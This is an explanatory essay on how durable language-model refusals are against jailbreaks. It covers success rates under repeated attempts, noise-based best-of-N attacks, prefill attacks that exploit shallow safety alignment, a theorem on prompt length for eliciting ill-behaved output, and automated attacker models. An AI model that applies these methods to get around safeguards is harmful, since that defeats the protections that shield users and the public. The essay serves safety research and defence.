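1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, twenty tries still break only 5% of the requests. If every request instead has an independent 5% chance of succeeding on each try, twenty tries break about 64% of them. An evaluator who tries each request once would measure about 5% in both cases and could not tell which model is more vulnerable to repeated attempts.

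Real requests probably vary in difficulty, so the table also includes an invented case in which a fifth of the requests have a 21% chance per try and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%.

| Chance of success per try | Broken after 1 try | After 20 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 21% for a fifth of requests, 1% for the rest | 5% | 34% | 71% |
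| 100% for one request in twenty, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can run the same attack twice on each request, with no memory carried over from the first run, and count the requests where it succeeds both times. Out of 1,000 requests, the attack would succeed twice on about 2 or 3 in the first case, 9 in the second and 50 in the third. The evaluator also has to recheck the successes, because a judge's random errors add up over many tries.

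When Hu and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B attacker 120 tries instead of one against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its success rate rose from 5.5% to 27.0%. If every try on every request had an independent 5.5% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99.9%. It may have fallen short because the target consistently refuses most of the requests, or because the attacker kept sending similar prompts. A version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained to attack had more than twice the success rate with the same number of tries, so a better attacker could succeed on many of the requests where the ordinary one failed. Estimating durability from a single attacker's failures may therefore overstate it, because some of those failures may be due to the attacker's limits.

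Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured how difficulty varies between requests. The attack repeatedly adds random noise to a harmful request and asks the model again. If each request has its own chance p of succeeding per try, the success rate after N tries is

success rate = average over all requests of [1 − (1 − p)^N].

Easy requests get through at small N, so the success rate at large N depends on the hardest ones. Earlier studies described the growth in success as a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli found that the exponent drifts as N grows, so extrapolating such a curve from a small test can be inaccurate. A statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between requests, fitted to at most 100 noisy versions of each, predicted the results for 10,000.

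The spread matters because a modest difference between models on a typical request can become a very large one on a hard request. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the fitted values imply that the median request has about a 4.6% chance of success per try, and that a request two standard deviations harder needs about 45 tries for an even chance of success. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the median is about 1.2%, and a request two standard deviations harder needs about 1,900 tries. The medians can't be used to rank the models' safety, because Biroli adjusted the amount of noise for each model.

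These were small open models, and most of the experiments added noise inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do. Under the theory, every request has some chance of success, so the theory cannot establish whether any request is permanently safe. It also does not cover attackers such as PAIR, which use the target's answers. Such an attacker may succeed more often than predicted if it uses refusals to improve its prompts, or less often if it stops finding new approaches. In Franco's tests, about half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 succeeded on the first of up to three steps. If the chance of success were the same small number at every step and for every request, only about a third would have. This difference is consistent with some requests being much easier than others.

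### Whether targets keep pace

Newer models seem to be better at stopping after they have begun to misbehave. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a record in which they appeared to have already started misbehaving, and measured how often they declined to continue. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size did. For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These experiments did not test jailbreaks by an attacker model, but they are evidence that safety training has improved on a related problem.

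Other results suggest the opposite. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that alignment failures rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with long reasoning in Qwen3-8B, and from 3.1% to 5.4% in the larger Qwen3-14B. If this holds for bigger models, the reasoning ability that helps a model attack others could also make it easier to attack. That would support a pessimistic forecast better than the attack results alone, although two small models from one family are thin evidence for it.

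The differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also make steady progress doubtful, even after allowing for the stronger attacker. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer Qwen would measure Fable 5's durability directly. Repeating this test for every major model, with each new generation of attackers, would show whether alignment regression is happening. On present evidence, old models become easier to break, but there is no good reason to think that each new generation is less safe than the last.

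### Why a suppressed answer can remain reachable

A target could improve every year and still never become unbreakable, if its training only makes harmful answers rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of this claim. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved part, P₊, and an ill-behaved part, P₋:

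P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has entered a prompt. A score from −1 to +1 measures how good or bad each sentence is. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However much ill-behaved text has come before, the next sentence from P₋ is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of that ratio averages more than a fixed number β.
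- The ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, for any margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. Each sentence of ill-behaved text is more likely to have come from P₋, so the model gives P₋ more weight when it continues. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β.

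Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. The ill-behaved part then has a weight of about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. If training made bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker's prompt would need to be only about 1.4 sentences longer. The theorem's most important consequence for durability is that a large reduction in how often a model misbehaves by default may add very little protection against a deliberate attack.

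Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract the model's ill-behaved part, so they drew prompts from a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The theory predicted that the original model would start to behave badly after about three sentences, and the observed length was similar. But they tested for a disagreeable personality and hostility to immigration, which are very different from technical help with a weapon. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a bad sentence is much easier to produce than a long set of correct instructions.

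The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists. An attacker still has to find it, and the proof gives no estimate of how long that takes against a commercial model whose ill-behaved part is unknown. In a conversation, each aligned reply from the target shifts the weight back towards the well-behaved part, so the guaranteed attack needs more text in total. Multi-turn attacks can still work better in practice, because prompts shorter than the theorem's sufficient length may also work.

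The weakest assumption is that the good and bad parts of the model stay distinguishable. Any model can be written as a mixture of the two, but nothing ensures that the bad part behaves consistently enough for every new sentence to count as further evidence. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the original one. They conjecture that human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

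Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) extend the theory without removing its main limits in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that if training only changes how likely each output is, every harmful output remains possible, and that filters with limited computing power may not catch them all. In their tests on a range of current models, harmful output fell as filtering got stronger, then levelled off above zero. However, they detected harm with keywords. A keyword check that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers would produce the same plateau, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

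*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, one set of weights cannot exactly meet separate requirements for harmful and harmless inputs. The proof treats the model as a very smooth function. If two such functions match exactly on one region, they must match everywhere connected to it, so a model that met both requirements would have to treat the two kinds of input alike. The theorem does not rule out a model that comes very close to meeting both requirements, and such a model could be safe enough in practice.

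### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues proposed a more concrete reason why refusals are fragile. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. In tests on 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the version without safety training begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

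The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making the model less likely to start one, without making it less likely to continue. For example, if training cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the chance of continuing at 90%, harmful answers fall from 45% to 0.09%. But an attacker who gets the model to start one still succeeds 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues confirmed this pattern by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer, which raised the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

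Most attackers in automated loops cannot write the target's first words, but they can still benefit from shallow alignment, because any prompt that gets the target to start cooperating may be enough. Shallow alignment is also a reason to expect repeated attempts to work, since random variation will occasionally produce an opening other than a refusal.

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. They also trained it on ordinary requests so that it would stay useful. After this training, attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The shallowness therefore comes at least partly from how developers trained these models, and they can change it.

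More recent studies confirm that the problem persists. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that recent open-weight models remain vulnerable when someone supplies the start of the model's answer, and that larger models are no safer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, which is a substantial improvement but leaves the problem far from solved.

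*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training stays shallow. Language models tend to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, even the model before safety training can finish it confidently. Training therefore has little to correct in the later words, and most of the learning happens at the start of the answer.

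The deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed protects the beginning of an answer, but harmful text placed partway through a refusal could still make the model abandon the refusal. Given 25 tokens of harmful text, a model trained this way failed 3.8% of the time when the text came at the start and 18.4% when it came at a random later point. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to recover at any point in its answer.

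A model can recognise harm deep into an answer even if its refusals are shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of this recognition become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, and that a developer can read them at any point and stop the answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but its method lets the decision come early. The model writes an explicit assessment before answering, so safety no longer depends on a fixed refusal phrase.

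The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and does not show that safety is merely a filter added on top. The original experiments used only Llama and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. It is an open question whether refusals in Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra are equally shallow, because outsiders cannot compare those models with versions that lack safety training.

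### Attacking first and patching

Developers can run automated attackers on their models before adversaries do, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Developers also have the target's weights, can attack with their own unreleased models, and don't risk an account ban. Better attackers therefore also give developers better tests, which is the strongest objection to the idea that using jailbroken models to attack other models creates a loop that only makes models less safe.

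Lyu and colleagues searched for the points at which Llama-2-7B-Chat was most likely to continue harmful text, and trained it to return to refusing from those points. On 200 HarmBench requests, this reduced PAIR's success rate from 7.5% to 1.0% and TAP's from 5.5% to 1.0%. The training used neither method, so some of the resistance carried over to attacks the model had not seen. But the attacks succeeded on only 15 and 11 requests before the training and two each afterwards, and Llama 2 was already unusually hard for automated attackers to break.

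Patching one weakness may leave others open or make them worse. Child-safety failures under tree search fell between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Franco treats as evidence that targeted fixes work, although the study has no record of what Anthropic changed. But Fable 5.1 was also far more vulnerable than Fable 5 to one-shot persuasion. A developer therefore has to rerun all the attacks after each patch, including those that used to fail.

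The benefits of patching also depend on who runs the model. Anthropic can replace Fable 5 on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the old one stays in use, and its refusals have to withstand every later attacker.

Imperfect refusals still hinder attackers, partly because a jailbroken answer may be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested this by training models to refuse maths or biology questions, whose answers could be checked after a jailbreak. With PAIR, accuracy on simple maths problems fell by up to 91%. Other methods reduced accuracy little, and a method's success rate did not predict the quality of the answers it obtained.

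If each try succeeds with probability p and a successful answer is correct with probability q, an attacker needs on average

1 / (p × q)

tries for one correct answer, assuming that the tries are independent. With p at 5% and q at 50%, that is 40 tries. Reducing p to 0.5% raises it to 400. At ten cents a try, the cost goes from $4 to $40, which would deter almost nobody. The extra 360 messages matter more, because each one gives a provider that monitors accounts another chance to notice the attack. The attacker also needs enough expertise to recognise the correct answer, and an adversary who has that expertise may need the model less.

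Refusals therefore protect more when combined with other layers than the success rates of attacks on the model alone suggest. The classifier trials show that such layers can hold up well against people, but they also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some harmful prompts can be impossible for any filter to distinguish from harmless ones in a reasonable time. In one proof, the attacker and the target model share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses a public key associated with the model. Ordinary jailbreaks do not work this way, so the result is a reason not to expect a perfect prompt filter, but it does not imply that existing filters will fail. Both theorems cover only filters that check prompts, while Anthropic's classifiers also check the answers.
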